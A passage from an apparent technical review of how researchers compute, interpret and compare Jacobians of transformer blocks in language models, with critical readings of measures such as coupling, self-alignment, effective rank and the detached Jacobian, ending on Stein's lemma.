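Linear fits and replacement tests can both miss small but steep departures from linearity, so researchers also compute a block's Jacobian at particular inputs. The function being differentiated varies between papers, so two matrices both called the "layer Jacobian" can describe different things.

### Computing the matrix

Deep learning software computes derivatives by automatic differentiation. While a block runs, the software records every elementary operation, such as a multiplication or an exponential. It then applies an exact derivative rule to each operation and combines the results using the chain rule. The only error is rounding, whereas an estimate from two nearby inputs would also have an error that depends on the distance between them.

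The software can work through its record backward or forward. A backward pass gives one row of the Jacobian, which contains the derivatives of one output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate. For one token in Llama 3.1 8B, the full matrix takes 4,096 backward passes, many of which the software can run together, and fills 67 megabytes at 32-bit precision. A forward pass gives the product Jδ for one chosen change δ without computing the full matrix, which is enough to test the first-order prediction in that direction.

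A Jacobian that covers every token in a text is far larger, and for 1,000 tokens it would fill 67 terabytes. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) therefore estimated only the largest factor by which attention can stretch a change to the whole text. They started with a random direction v, computed Jv with a forward pass and JᵀJv with a backward pass, and rescaled the result to length 1. They then used the result as the new v, repeating these steps 50 times. Each repetition turns the vector further towards the direction that attention stretches most. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the factor was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly as the square root of the number of tokens.

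### What stays fixed

When researchers compute a Jacobian for one token, they vary that token's vector and keep its position and the other tokens' vectors as they were in the original text. The token's attention weights still change, because they depend partly on its vector. The layer's updates to later tokens would also change, but this Jacobian doesn't include those changes.

The Jacobians of the block's two parts combine by the chain rule. Let J_A be the Jacobian of attention with its normalisation, taken at x, and J_M that of the feed-forward network with its normalisation, taken at x′. Then:

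block Jacobian = (I + J_M)(I + J_A)

update Jacobian = J_A + J_M + J_M J_A

The product J_M J_A describes changes that pass through attention and then through the feed-forward network.

A paper's notation can make it unclear whether its Jacobian includes the identity. Patrawala and colleagues first use "Layer" for the function that returns a layer's whole output, but in their Jacobian experiments the same symbol stands for the layer's contribution alone, so their J is the update Jacobian. They report many eigenvalues near −1. In the update Jacobian, an eigenvalue of −1 means that the update completely cancels a change in the residual stream. In the block's Jacobian, which includes the identity, complete cancellation would appear as 0, and −1 would mean that the change came out reversed.

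### How far the prediction reaches

To find out how far a Jacobian remains useful, one can compare its predictions with the block's true response to larger and larger changes:

1. Choose a direction and a small change δ along it, and compute the predicted change in the update, Jδ.
2. Run the block at x + δ and subtract the original update. This gives the true change.
3. Divide the length of the difference between the two by the length of the true change.
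4. Repeat with larger δ until the error exceeds whatever limit the application allows.

For the function x² at x = 3, the predicted change is 6δ and the true change is 6δ + δ². The relative error is 1.6 per cent for δ = 0.1 and 14 per cent for δ = 1. For a smooth function and small δ, the relative error is at most roughly proportional to δ, so it should approach zero as δ shrinks. If it levels off above zero, either the Jacobian is wrong or rounding error dominates.

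Patrawala and colleagues ran this test on 46 randomly chosen Jacobians of layers that partly cancel the previous layer's update. For each one, they changed the input by α times the previous layer's update to the same token. They report an error of about 5 per cent for |α| below 0.1, but they list values of α from −0.5 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, so the 5 per cent probably applies to |α| = 0.1. If the remainder is mainly quadratic, the error should be about 0.5 per cent at α = 0.01 and 25 per cent at α = 0.5.

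The percentage is relative to the change in the update, which is usually a stricter standard than the change in the whole output. The copied input adds the same δ to the true and the predicted output, so the update and the output have the same absolute error. If the update changes by a tenth of δ's length, a 5 per cent error in the update is about half a per cent of the change in the output. But the output is the stricter standard when a layer cancels most of δ. If the update changes by −0.9δ, the output changes by 0.1δ, and a 5 per cent error in the update is 45 per cent of the change in the output.

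This check supports local linearity in a direction that matters for these layers. It doesn't cover other directions, or layers without the cancellation. The step it tests is also small compared with the distance between inputs. If the previous update was a fifth as long as the residual stream, α = 0.1 moves the input by 2 per cent of its length. Two vectors of equal length at right angles are 141 per cent of that length apart. A Jacobian could therefore pass this test at both inputs and still be useless for predicting one output from the other.

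In a related experiment, Patrawala and colleagues varied α from −1 to 1 and measured the cosine between the previous layer's update and the next layer's response. The cosine changed almost linearly with α, and the cancellation began to weaken only at α above 2. This suggests the response stays regular well beyond α = 0.1. But a cosine describes only one angle, so its regularity doesn't show that the Jacobian predicts the full response.

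To study how small changes grow through many layers, Jaca and colleagues shifted a token's initial vector by different distances r and measured how far apart the resulting vectors were in later layers. In the middle of the network, this separation was proportional to r raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, where a linear response would give a power of 1. At very small r the separation stopped shrinking, because 16-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart and can't represent smaller differences.

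An exponent of 1 is necessary for a linear response but doesn't prove one. The absolute value function at zero also gives an exponent of 1, since a shift of δ in either direction changes the output by |δ|, but no single slope predicts both changes. Comparing the response with Jδ would detect this, because it checks the direction of the response as well as its size.

### Freezing the coefficients

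A Jacobian describes how the output changes, but J(x)x doesn't generally equal the output. Golden freezes the scales, gate values and attention weights to obtain a matrix that does reproduce the output when multiplied by x. Golden calls this matrix the "detached" Jacobian, after the PyTorch operation that makes automatic differentiation treat a value as a constant.

For a text with token embeddings x₀ to x_k, the method gives one matrix J⁺ᵢ per token, and together they reproduce the final vector:

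y = J⁺₀x₀ + J⁺₁x₁ + … + J⁺_k x_k

This requires linear layers without added constants, which many open-weight models have. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the relative error was about one in a million at 32-bit precision in Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models. In a later version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden reduced the error to below 10⁻¹³ with 64-bit numbers. The ordinary Jacobian's result was far from the output in the same test.

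The detached Jacobian differs from the true one because it omits the terms for how the coefficients respond to the input. Jaca and colleagues write out the true Jacobian of a SwiGLU feed-forward network, before normalisation, as

J(x) = W_down [diag(s) W_up + diag(d) W_gate]

Here s contains the gate values at x, and d describes how sensitive the network's hidden values are to changes in the gates' inputs. The first term, which is the only one in the detached Jacobian, gives the effect of changing the numbers the gates multiply while the gates stay fixed. The second term gives the effect of changing the gates.

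Attention splits in the same way. When the input changes, attention averages slightly different vectors and weights them slightly differently. The detached Jacobian includes the first effect and omits the second. The second effect disappears if all of a token's attention weight falls on one token, but Jaca and colleagues found that the weights were usually more spread out. The entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread, fluctuated between 0.4 and 0.8 of its maximum.

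### Why the input vector goes to zero

The difference between the two Jacobians is easiest to see in normalisation. A normalisation that divides a vector by its length maps x = (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8). The detached Jacobian is computed with the divisor fixed at 5, so it is one fifth of the identity matrix. Multiplying it by x gives the exact output.

The true Jacobian also accounts for the change in length:

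J(x) = (1/‖x‖) (I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²)

The term xxᵀ/‖x‖² projects any vector onto x, and the formula subtracts this projection, so J(x)x = 0. This is correct because lengthening x from (3, 4) to (3.3, 4.4) leaves the output at (0.6, 0.8). The detached Jacobian wrongly predicts that the output will grow by a tenth. For a change at right angles to x, such as (−0.4, 0.3), both matrices predict a response of (−0.08, 0.06), close to the true response of (−0.083, 0.056).

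An attention or feed-forward sublayer that first normalises its input inherits this property, so its true Jacobian sends x to about zero, whereas the detached Jacobian of the feed-forward sublayer sends x to the sublayer's entire output.

In a ReLU network without added constants, however, doubling the input doubles the output. The slope along x is therefore the output itself, so the ordinary Jacobian reproduces the output, J(x)x = f(x). Golden builds on earlier work with image-denoising networks of this kind and detaches parts of the transformer to obtain the same property at one input.

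The cancellation is only partial in a block with two sublayers. Scaling x leaves the attention output a = Attn(Norm(x)) unchanged but changes the direction of x′ = x + a, which the feed-forward network receives. Since J_A sends x to zero and J_M sends x′ to zero, the update Jacobian sends x to J_M x = −J_M a. This is small if attention adds little that the feed-forward network responds to. The block's Jacobian then sends x to approximately x, because the skip connection still carries the change in length. The argument also requires normalisation before each sublayer. Patrawala and colleagues note that OLMo 2 normalises each sublayer's output instead, so the cancellation isn't guaranteed there.

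### An exact matrix for every input

Exact reconstruction at one input is a weak condition on a matrix. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, it gives only 4,096 equations for nearly 17 million entries. For any vectors x and y with x not zero, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² sends x to y. Any function can therefore be written as A(x)x at every non-zero input if the matrix A can change with the input.

Golden's matrices contain more information than this because they come from the model's own weights, but unlike the true Jacobian, they depend on what one chooses to freeze. For example, a single SwiGLU unit computes (w·x)σ(w·x)(z·x), where w and z are weight vectors and σ is the smooth function in the gate. Golden freezes the first two factors, which leaves a multiple of z. One could instead freeze σ(w·x) and z·x, which leaves a multiple of w. Both choices reproduce the output exactly, but they attribute it to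 different directions in the input.

Exact reconstruction also does not show that different inputs share a matrix. For example, the frozen form of x · x is multiplication by 3 at x = 3 and by −3 at x = −3, and it is exact at both. Golden therefore calls transformers "pointwise" linear, in contrast to piecewise-linear ReLU networks. Even the matrix for a text's first token changes when the model adds a word to the end.

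A detached Jacobian divides the model's actual output among the input tokens, which is useful for explaining a single prediction. The true Jacobian is needed to predict how the output would change if the input were slightly different, and to test for uniformity.

### True Jacobians in three language models

Fernando and Guitchounts computed true Jacobians for every block of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They ran each model on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text and kept the last token's vector at every layer. They then passed each vector through an isolated copy of the block at 32-bit precision and differentiated the whole output, including the input that the residual connection adds back.

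One of their questions was how close the matrices are to symmetric. A symmetric matrix stretches, shrinks or reverses vectors along a set of perpendicular axes, without rotating them. Fernando and Guitchounts took the 64 input directions that a matrix stretches most and measured how much they overlap with the 64 directions in which the results point. The overlap, which they call self-alignment, is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. They calculated it from each block's average Jacobian over the 1,000 samples:

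| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.073 | 0.299 | 0.556 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.061 | 0.660 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.428 | 0.653 | 0.859 |
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.635 | 0.951 | 0.979 |

The paper describes late layers as near-symmetric, which fits OLMo better than Llama. But the overlap clearly rises with depth in all three trained models.

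When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity, the pattern largely disappeared. The self-alignment of Llama's update Jacobians stayed below about 0.20 at every depth. The late blocks therefore look symmetric mainly because of the skip connection, while their updates are far from symmetric.

To see why, let J = I + R, where R is the update Jacobian. The input directions that J stretches most are eigenvectors of JᵀJ = I + R + Rᵀ + RᵀR, and the corresponding output directions are eigenvectors of JJᵀ = I + R + Rᵀ + RRᵀ. These products differ only in their last terms, which become negligible as R shrinks. A small enough update Jacobian therefore usually gives a self-alignment near 1, whatever the update computes.

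This asymmetry also affects how to interpret the cancellation results. Patrawala and colleagues averaged each update Jacobian with its transpose and examined the eigenvalues of the result. For the directions most prominent in the previous layer's update, the eigenvalues clustered near −1 and near 0.5, which they interpret as complete reversal and reinforcement, respectively. Such an eigenvalue describes only the part of the response that lies along the original direction. If an update responds to every change with an equally long change at right angles, all these eigenvalues are zero, even though the layer responds strongly. The averaged matrix can therefore show that a layer opposes a direction, but it can't rule out that the layer also responds at right angles to it.

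### How much of the Jacobian comes from the update

Fernando and Guitchounts report that in Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio of the update Jacobian's norm to the whole Jacobian's falls from 0.963 to 0.518. These are Frobenius norms, so 0.518 doesn't mean that the update supplies 52 per cent of the matrix.

If the diagonal entries of the update Jacobian average about zero, a ratio of 0.963 means that a random change to the input alters the update by about 3.6 times the length of that change (as a root mean square). At a ratio of 0.518, the factor is about 0.6. So even where the identity is most dominant, the update's response is more than half as large as the change that the skip connection copies. A few strongly stretched directions could account for much of this response, so most directions may produce a weaker one.

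The paper doesn't specify whether these ratios come from individual Jacobians or, like the self-alignment values, from averaged ones. Averaging reduces the parts of the update that vary between inputs but leaves the identity unchanged. If the ratios come from averages, the typical ratio for a single input is probably higher.

In the untrained OLMo model, the middle and late layers were already almost symmetric, with overlaps of 0.951 and 0.979. Training lowered the overlap at every depth, moving the early and middle layers further from symmetry than the late ones. The paper's abstract calls the trend across depth "learned rather than architectural", but its results section more accurately attributes it to both architecture and training.

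### Composing the layers

By the chain rule, the product of all the blocks' Jacobians predicts how a small change to the first block's input affects the final vector. Fernando and Guitchounts calculated the effective rank of such products, defining the term differently from Whipp. They squared each singular value (the factor by which the matrix stretches one of its principal directions) and divided it by the sum of the squares to get a share pᵢ. The effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). A matrix that stretches k directions equally and maps the rest to zero has an effective rank of k.

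The effective rank was about 436 for Llama's last block alone, but 6.7 for all 32 blocks together. It was 5.9 for Gemma's 42 blocks. For OLMo, it was 326 before training and about 42 after, so the concentration is mostly learned.

Effective rank measures how unequally a matrix stretches different directions, so Fernando and Guitchounts overstate their result when they conclude that only about seven of the 4,096 input directions survive to the end of Llama. A matrix that stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and another by a factor of 1 has an effective rank of only 1.06, though the second direction passes through at full length. Small inequalities also compound across blocks. If every block stretched the same direction by a factor of 1.5 and left the others unchanged, each block would have an effective rank close to 4,096. After 32 blocks, that direction would have grown by a factor of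 over 400,000, and the effective rank of the product would be almost exactly 1.

The skip connection doesn't appear to cause the concentration. In a further test, Fernando and Guitchounts separated each averaged Jacobian into a part determined by its eigenvalues and a remainder, which is zero for symmetric matrices. Removing the remainder from every block raised Llama's effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4. The increase was similar when they did this to the update Jacobians and then added the identity back. Both tests involve multiplying matrices, not running an altered model, so their results apply only to the linearised network.

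A low effective rank also does not directly show whether the transformation is the same for every input, because a chain of fixed matrices could produce it as easily as a chain that changes from one text to the next.

### Attention with only one token

The Jacobians in this study don't capture how attention weights change with the input, because Fernando and Guitchounts gave each isolated block a single vector, without the other tokens from its text. With only one token to attend to, the softmax weight is always 1, so the part of the Jacobian that describes changes in attention weights is zero.

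The effect on the rest of the matrix could also be large. Suppose a token in the original text gives 5 per cent of its attention to itself. In the isolated block it gives 100 per cent, so the path through its own averaged vector is 20 times as strong. The feed-forward network then receives x plus the wrong attention output, and its Jacobian is taken at a point the model may never have reached on that text.

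The matrices are therefore exact derivatives, but of a block that processes each vector as a one-token text. This may make them look more alike across inputs than the block's Jacobians in the original context. With only one token, the attention weight is fixed at 1, so each head applies the same matrix to every normalised vector. This removes one of the main ways a block can treat two inputs differently, though the feed-forward gates and normalisation scales still vary. Including the effect of attention requires differentiating the block with the other tokens' vectors in place.

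## Comparing Jacobians across inputs

Testing a block for uniformity means comparing its Jacobians at different inputs. Researchers have compared Jacobians across tokens, prompts and layers, using scores that are sensitive to different kinds of mismatch. Depending on the score, a high value can mean that two matrices are almost identical or only that they share a few output directions.

### Measures for whole matrices

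The simplest measure treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine between the two lists:

cos(J₁, J₂) = ⟨J₁, J₂⟩ / (‖J₁‖ ‖J₂‖)

Here ⟨J₁, J₂⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm. The cosine is 1 if one matrix is a positive multiple of the other, −1 if it is a negative multiple, and about 0 if the matrices are unrelated.

For Jacobians at many inputs, a single number can summarise the agreement:

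shared fraction = ‖mean J‖² / mean ‖J‖²

The shared fraction is the largest share of the Jacobians' squared norm that a single fixed matrix can account for, so it is roughly an R² for slopes instead of outputs. It is 1 if all the Jacobians are equal.

The two measures treat scale differently. If J₂ is three times J₁, the cosine is 1 but the shared fraction is 0.8. This matters in transformers because normalisation makes a block less sensitive to changes in long vectors than in short ones. A block's Jacobians could therefore have a cosine of 1 for every pair of tokens and still differ in scale.

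The shared fraction is about 1/N even for N unrelated Jacobians of equal norm, because each matrix contributes to the average and so partly matches it. The corrected fraction is (N × shared fraction − 1)/(N − 1), which is about 0 for unrelated matrices.

### Random vectors instead of full matrices

Full Jacobians at 50 inputs to one block of Llama 3.1 8B would take 204,800 backward passes. Both measures need only sums of products, and random vectors can estimate these much more cheaply. Draw a vector v whose coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so that its covariance is the identity matrix. One forward pass at each input gives J₁v and J₂v, and the expected value of their dot product is

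E[(J₁v)·(J₂v)] = E[vᵀJ₁ᵀJ₂v] = tr(J₁ᵀJ₂) = ⟨J₁, J₂⟩

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second step holds because E[vvᵀ] is the identity. Setting J₂ equal to J₁ gives ‖J₁‖², so the same vectors also give the denominators.

The shared fraction for N inputs takes four steps:

1. Draw one vector v and use it at every input.
2. Compute Jᵢv at each input, keeping the other tokens' vectors fixed. For the update Jacobian, subtract v from the result.
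3. Record the squared length of the average of these N vectors, and the average of their squared lengths.
4. Repeat with new draws of v, then divide the total of the first quantity by the total of the second.

With 100 draws and 50 inputs, this takes 5,000 forward passes. Accuracy depends on how evenly the Jacobians stretch different directions. If they stretch all 4,096 directions equally, a single normally distributed v estimates the cosine with a standard error of at most about 0.02. If one direction dominates, the standard error from a single draw can reach 1.4, and 1,000 draws reduce it only to about 0.04.

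Drawing v with identity covariance gives every direction equal weight. But real inputs may differ mostly along a few directions, so the measured difference between two Jacobians could come mainly from directions in which inputs barely vary. One can instead draw v with the covariance of the residual stream, which weights each direction by how much the inputs vary along it. The result may then depend on a few outlier coordinates, as R² often does.

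### Agreement that needs no explanation

The skip connection raises the cosine in the same way as it raises the linearity score. Suppose two update Jacobians have equal norms, diagonal entries that average zero, and a cosine of c. If ρ is the norm of the update Jacobian divided by that of the whole Jacobian, then

cosine of the whole Jacobians = 1 − ρ²(1 − c)

Fernando and Guitchounts found an early ratio of 0.963 and a late ratio of 0.518 in Llama 3.1 8B. At these ratios, even if the update Jacobians were completely unrelated, the whole Jacobians would have a cosine of 0.07 early and 0.73 late. The identity matrix alone could therefore make agreement rise with depth, so a test of uniformity should compare the update Jacobians.

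Even update Jacobians can agree without training. In a wide ReLU feed-forward network with random weights and no biases, two inputs at right angles turn on independent halves of the units. About a quarter of the units are on for both inputs, and half are on for each, so the cosine between the two Jacobians is about ½. For inputs at an angle θ (in radians), it is 1 − θ/π. With SwiGLU, the cosine would be much closer to zero, because the numbers that multiply each weight vector often change sign between inputs. Whether a cosine of 0.5 in a trained model is remarkable could therefore depend on the design.

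### Coupling between update Jacobians

The largest comparison of update Jacobians, by Aubry and colleagues, covers more than 30 language models. It compares the leading singular vectors of the Jacobians rather than taking the cosine between whole matrices. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as J = USVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are the output directions J maps them to, and the diagonal of S contains the singular values in descending order.

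To compare J with another Jacobian J′, they take the K leading directions of J′ and apply J to them:

A = U′ᵀ J V′

If J has the same leading directions as J′, then A is a diagonal matrix containing J's own K largest singular values. The coupling score measures how far A is from this ideal:

coupling = 1 − ‖A − S‖ / (s₁ + … + s_K)

Here S contains only the K largest singular values, s₁ to s_K. This score requires both input and output directions to match, unlike measures that compare only output directions.

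The denominator makes high scores easy to get. If the two Jacobians are unrelated, A is close to zero, and the error is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. With 10 equal singular values, unrelated Jacobians score about 0.68. With 409 equal singular values, a tenth of the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, they score about 0.95, and exactly opposite Jacobians would score 0.90. If one singular value is much larger than the rest, the score for unrelated Jacobians falls towards 0. Coupling scores therefore depend on the spread of the singular values as well as on alignment. Dividing instead by the square root of the summed squares, which the paper's general formula allows, would put the score for unrelated Jacobians near 0 whatever the singular values are.

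### Evidence across tokens

Testing uniformity requires comparing the same layer at different inputs. The closest evidence in the paper is a set of plots comparing Jacobians at different tokens. For a token's effect on its own update, A has a strong diagonal and small entries elsewhere in trained models, but not in untrained ones. This suggests that the leading input and output directions are similar from token to token.

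Aubry and colleagues also compared the effects of one token on several later tokens, and the effects of several earlier tokens on a single later one. These Jacobians contain no identity matrix to subtract, because the skip connection never copies one token's vector into another's. The coupling was clear for some pairs of tokens and weaker for others, so the path through attention appears less uniform.

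The method allows the two Jacobians to come from different layers, in which case the plots vary both token and layer. These plots can still show that a layer's Jacobians are similar across tokens. If the Jacobians at all tokens share their leading directions with one reference matrix from another layer, they must also share those directions with each other.

A more serious limitation is that the plots show absolute values. If J′ = −J, then A = −S, and the plot looks the same as one for identical Jacobians. The block in the earlier example, which adds Bx to half of its inputs and subtracts it from the other half, would appear perfectly coupled, although its update R² is 0. Differences in strength can also occur even when the diagonal is clean. If one Jacobian stretches two directions by 2 and 1 and the other stretches them by 1 and 2, A is still diagonal.

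The tokens in each comparison also come from a single prompt. They share a subject and much of their context, so agreement between their Jacobians doesn't show that a layer transforms computer code and Japanese prose in the same way.

The contrast with untrained models is also weaker evidence than it looks. In a random network, no small set of directions dominates, so a moderate change to the Jacobian can replace its leading singular vectors almost entirely. Two Jacobians of the random ReLU network can therefore have a cosine of ½ and almost no coupling. The contrast could arise because training made the Jacobians more alike across tokens, or because it created a few dominant directions that are easy to recognise at every token.

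### Evidence across layers

The paper's best-known results compare different layers at the same token. Aubry and colleagues averaged the coupling over all pairs of layers, using the last token of prompts from six benchmark datasets. Models with higher average coupling scored better on the Open LLM Leaderboard (R² = 0.8), and coupling predicted the score better than parameter count, layer count or vector size did.

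Part of this correlation could come from the scoring formula, because models with more evenly spread singular values get higher coupling scores even if their layers are unrelated. The correlation persisted for other choices of K, but the spread of the singular values affects the score at every K. Many of the 30 models are also related, such as the three sizes of Llama 2 and the CodeLlama models trained from them, so they aren't independent data points.

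In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, coupling between layers was low at first and rose throughout training, most strongly between neighbouring layers. Coupling also rose in three small image transformers, where it correlated closely with accuracy (R² = 0.93). But those measurements come from successive checkpoints, and any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated across them.

None of this directly shows whether a layer applies the same transformation to every input. If every layer of a model had the update Jacobian B at one token and an unrelated C at another, the layers would be perfectly coupled at each token, but no layer would be uniform. If every layer instead applied its own fixed matrix, and these matrices were unrelated, each layer would be perfectly uniform, but the coupling across layers would be no better than chance.

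If every Jacobian were independent of the input, the coupling between layers couldn't change with the prompt. When Aubry and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to school mathematics questions, coupling rose somewhat in Llama models and fell in Phi-2. The changes were slight, but they indirectly show that the leading directions or their strengths depend somewhat on the text.

Aubry and colleagues also consider an idealised model in which all layers share the same singular vectors and each layer's input directions equal its output directions, so a change passes through the network along fixed axes. Fernando and Guitchounts tested a consequence of this model in Llama 3.1 8B by measuring how much the 64 leading output directions of one layer overlap with the 64 leading input directions of the next. In the idealised model the overlap would be 1. For the update Jacobians it averaged 0.019,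 compared with 0.016 for unrelated directions. In OLMo 3 7B it averaged 0.060 and reached 0.15 in some middle layers.

These results don't contradict the coupling plots, which compare outputs with outputs and inputs with inputs. But they make the idealised model implausible for Llama, unless averaging over 1,000 texts and running each block on a single token removed the alignment.

### Why coupling can rise while the linearity score falls

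Razzhigaev and colleagues found that linearity scores fell during pretraining, but Aubry and colleagues report that coupling and "linearity" both rose. The results are compatible because the two papers measure different things.

The rise in "linearity" means that a token's path through the layers became straighter. The paper's score is 1 for a perfectly straight path and higher for a less direct one. The score averaged 6.54 in untrained models and 4.25 in trained ones. A path of L steps in independent random directions scores about √L, which is 6.3 for 40 layers. Untrained models therefore move each token almost at random, while successive updates in trained models point in more similar directions.

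Coupling can rise while the linearity score falls because only the linearity score depends on the size of the update. Suppose that before training, the update has a tenth of the output's norm and an update R² of 0, so the linearity score is 0.99. If training raises the norm ratio to 0.5 and the update R² to 0.8, the score falls to 0.95, even though a matrix now predicts most of the update. Meanwhile, the update Jacobians could have become much more alike.

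Aubry and colleagues found that training changes the residual stream in a way that could have this effect. In untrained models, updates were about the same size at every layer, so they became smaller relative to the growing stream. After training, the length of the vectors grew roughly exponentially with depth in most models, so the updates grew in proportion to the stream. If the stream grows by 5 per cent at each layer and each update is at right angles to it, the norm ratio stays at about 0.3. An update that no matrix could predict would then give a linearity score of about 0.91 at every depth, whereas with updates of constant size the score would keep rising towards 1.

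The coupling that rose in the published training curves was also between layers, and it can increase without any layer becoming more uniform across inputs. Determining whether uniformity rises or falls during training would require tracking the cosine between the same layer's update Jacobians at different inputs.

### Fifty Jacobians per layer

Skifstad and colleagues computed 50 Jacobians for each layer of Gemma-2-2B, each at the last token of a different prompt, and measured the similarity of each pair within a layer. For arbitrary prompts, similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, such as clouds, it was more consistent across layers, at around 0.5 in the middle.

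They first plotted the singular values, which had very similar profiles at different inputs, with a sharp peak at the top. This alone isn't evidence of uniformity, since two matrices can have identical singular values and no directions in common. Their similarity score therefore compares the m leading output directions, weighted by singular value:

similarity = ‖(U₁S₁)ᵀ(U₂S₂)‖* / (‖S₁‖ ‖S₂‖)

The starred norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and the U and S matrices contain only the m leading directions and values. The input directions V don't appear. The score equals the highest cosine that the two truncated matrices can reach if one is free to rotate or reflect the inputs of either. The following values, calculated from the formulas, show the consequences for pairs of matrices that each have one input and one output direction:

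| Second matrix compared with the first | Cosine | Shared fraction | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three times as large | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Opposite sign | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Same output direction, inputs at right angles | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Same input direction, outputs at right angles | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The fourth row poses the biggest problem for uniformity. A layer could write to the same few output directions for every prompt but respond to a different input feature each time. The layer's similarity score would be 1, even though a Jacobian from one prompt would be useless for predicting its response to another.

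The score can also be high when two matrices agree only in a few leading output directions. If they share one output direction that accounts for 80 per cent of the summed squares of the m leading singular values in each matrix, the score is about 0.8 even if all the other directions are unrelated. This is a real possibility because the singular values are sharply peaked. However, Skifstad and colleagues have a good reason to keep m small. As m approaches the full dimension, the output directions of any two matrices span nearly the same space, and the score stops detecting differences.

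Their Jacobians include the skip connection, which affects this score less straightforwardly than it affects the cosine. The identity preserves the strength of every direction, so it can't by itself make a few directions stand out. If the leading singular values are far above 1, the update must be responsible for them, and their agreement across prompts is evidence about the update. If they are close to 1, the leading directions may just be those that the update leaves unchanged. The published plots normalise the singular values, so they don't show which is the case.

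The skip connection also changes which directions count as leading. If a layer completely cancels changes in some direction, as the results of Patrawala and colleagues suggest some layers do, the whole Jacobian sends that direction to zero. The direction then ranks last and the score excludes it, however strongly the update responds to it. The directions a layer cancels could therefore differ entirely between two prompts without lowering its similarity score.

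For comparison, Skifstad and colleagues scored random orthogonal matrices, which shows how much alignment to expect by chance. The identity plus random updates of realistic size would be a better baseline, because it would include any agreement the skip connection produces.

### Prompts from different domains

Similar tests on Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3 8B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave the same general pattern. Skifstad and colleagues also mixed code prompts with Japanese text or with adversarial prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Jacobians from the same type of text resembled each other more than Jacobians from different types, which were still somewhat similar.

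This difference is evidence that a layer doesn't have exactly the same Jacobian everywhere, because if it did, the subject and language of the prompt wouldn't matter. The difference is more convincing than the scores themselves, because the skip connection and the omission of input directions affect both kinds of pair. But it doesn't show how much the update Jacobians differ, since the score could miss most of the change.

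A test of their steering method gives a rough idea of how much it matters in practice when the Jacobians come from a different input. The method uses precomputed Jacobians to push a model's vectors towards a target at each layer. When the Jacobians came from a code prompt and the input was Japanese, linearisation errors grew and the theoretical bound on the tracking error became looser. The actual tracking stayed stable, but the controller measures the remaining error at every layer and corrects for it, so it can succeed with fairly inaccurate Jacobians.

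### Other sets of Jacobians

Fernando and Guitchounts have the data for a more direct test, but they don't report a measure of agreement across inputs. Dividing the squared norm of each block's average Jacobian by the average squared norm of its 1,000 individual Jacobians would give the fraction shared across inputs. Subtracting the identity from each Jacobian first would give the shared fraction for the block's update alone, but only for blocks that process a single token.

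In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) study feed-forward networks without the skip connection, using sparse autoencoder features as coordinates. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. They trained one autoencoder on a network's inputs and another on its outputs, and penalised large entries in the Jacobian between the two sets of features. Each token activates only 32 input features and 32 output features, so its Jacobian has at most 1,024 non-zero entries.

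With the penalty, most of these entries became very small, while the autoencoders reconstructed the vectors nearly as well as before. Far more entries became small in trained Pythia models than in randomised versions, so the sparse connections don't come from the penalty alone. Farnik and colleagues also report that the feed-forward network is approximately linear in these coordinates.

Neither finding shows that the same transformation applies to every input. Sparsity means that each output feature depends on few input features at a given token, but these could be different features at the next token. The response to a feature can be a straight line at every token and still have a different slope each time. One could test for uniformity by taking pairs of features that are active together at many tokens and measuring how much each pair's Jacobian entry varies across those tokens. If the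 entry hardly varied for most pairs, one fixed table of connections would describe the network, and the input would only determine which rows and columns were in use.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) covers a wider range of text, with 96 prompts from 16 datasets, including Wikipedia in six languages, Python and JavaScript code, and poems. For each of four models, it computes 768 Jacobians from the middle block at one token to the last block at the next token. The skip connection doesn't link different tokens, so these matrices contain no copied input. But they span half the network, so a difference between two of them could come from any block in that half.

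*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* displays the matrices using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. This can show whether Jacobians from code and those from Swahili text form separate groups. However, the analysis normally subtracts the average first, so judging how uniform the Jacobians are requires comparing the distances between groups with the size of the average Jacobian.

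## Averaging Jacobians over inputs

A fitted matrix summarises a layer's outputs over many inputs, while a Jacobian describes the layer's slopes at only one. Averaging the Jacobians over many inputs makes them directly comparable to the fitted matrix. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* found that the two matrices clearly differ in transformer layers, but for a function of the input alone they would be equal if the inputs were Gaussian. This equality leads to a guarantee that similar Jacobians produce a good linear fit. It also offers one explanation of why averaged Jacobians are useful for reading a model's internal vectors.

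### Stein's lemma

Statisticians call the equality Stein's lemma. For a single Gaussian input x with mean 0 and variance σ², the proof takes one integration by parts. The density p has the slope p′(x) = −x p(x)/σ², so

E[f′(x)] = ∫ f′(x) p(x) dx = −∫ f(x) p′(x) dx = E[x f(x)] / σ²

The last expression is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input, which is the slope of the least-squares line. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, derive the version for vectors in the same way. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and W the least-squares matrix, then

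mean J = Cov(f(x), x) Σ⁻¹ = W

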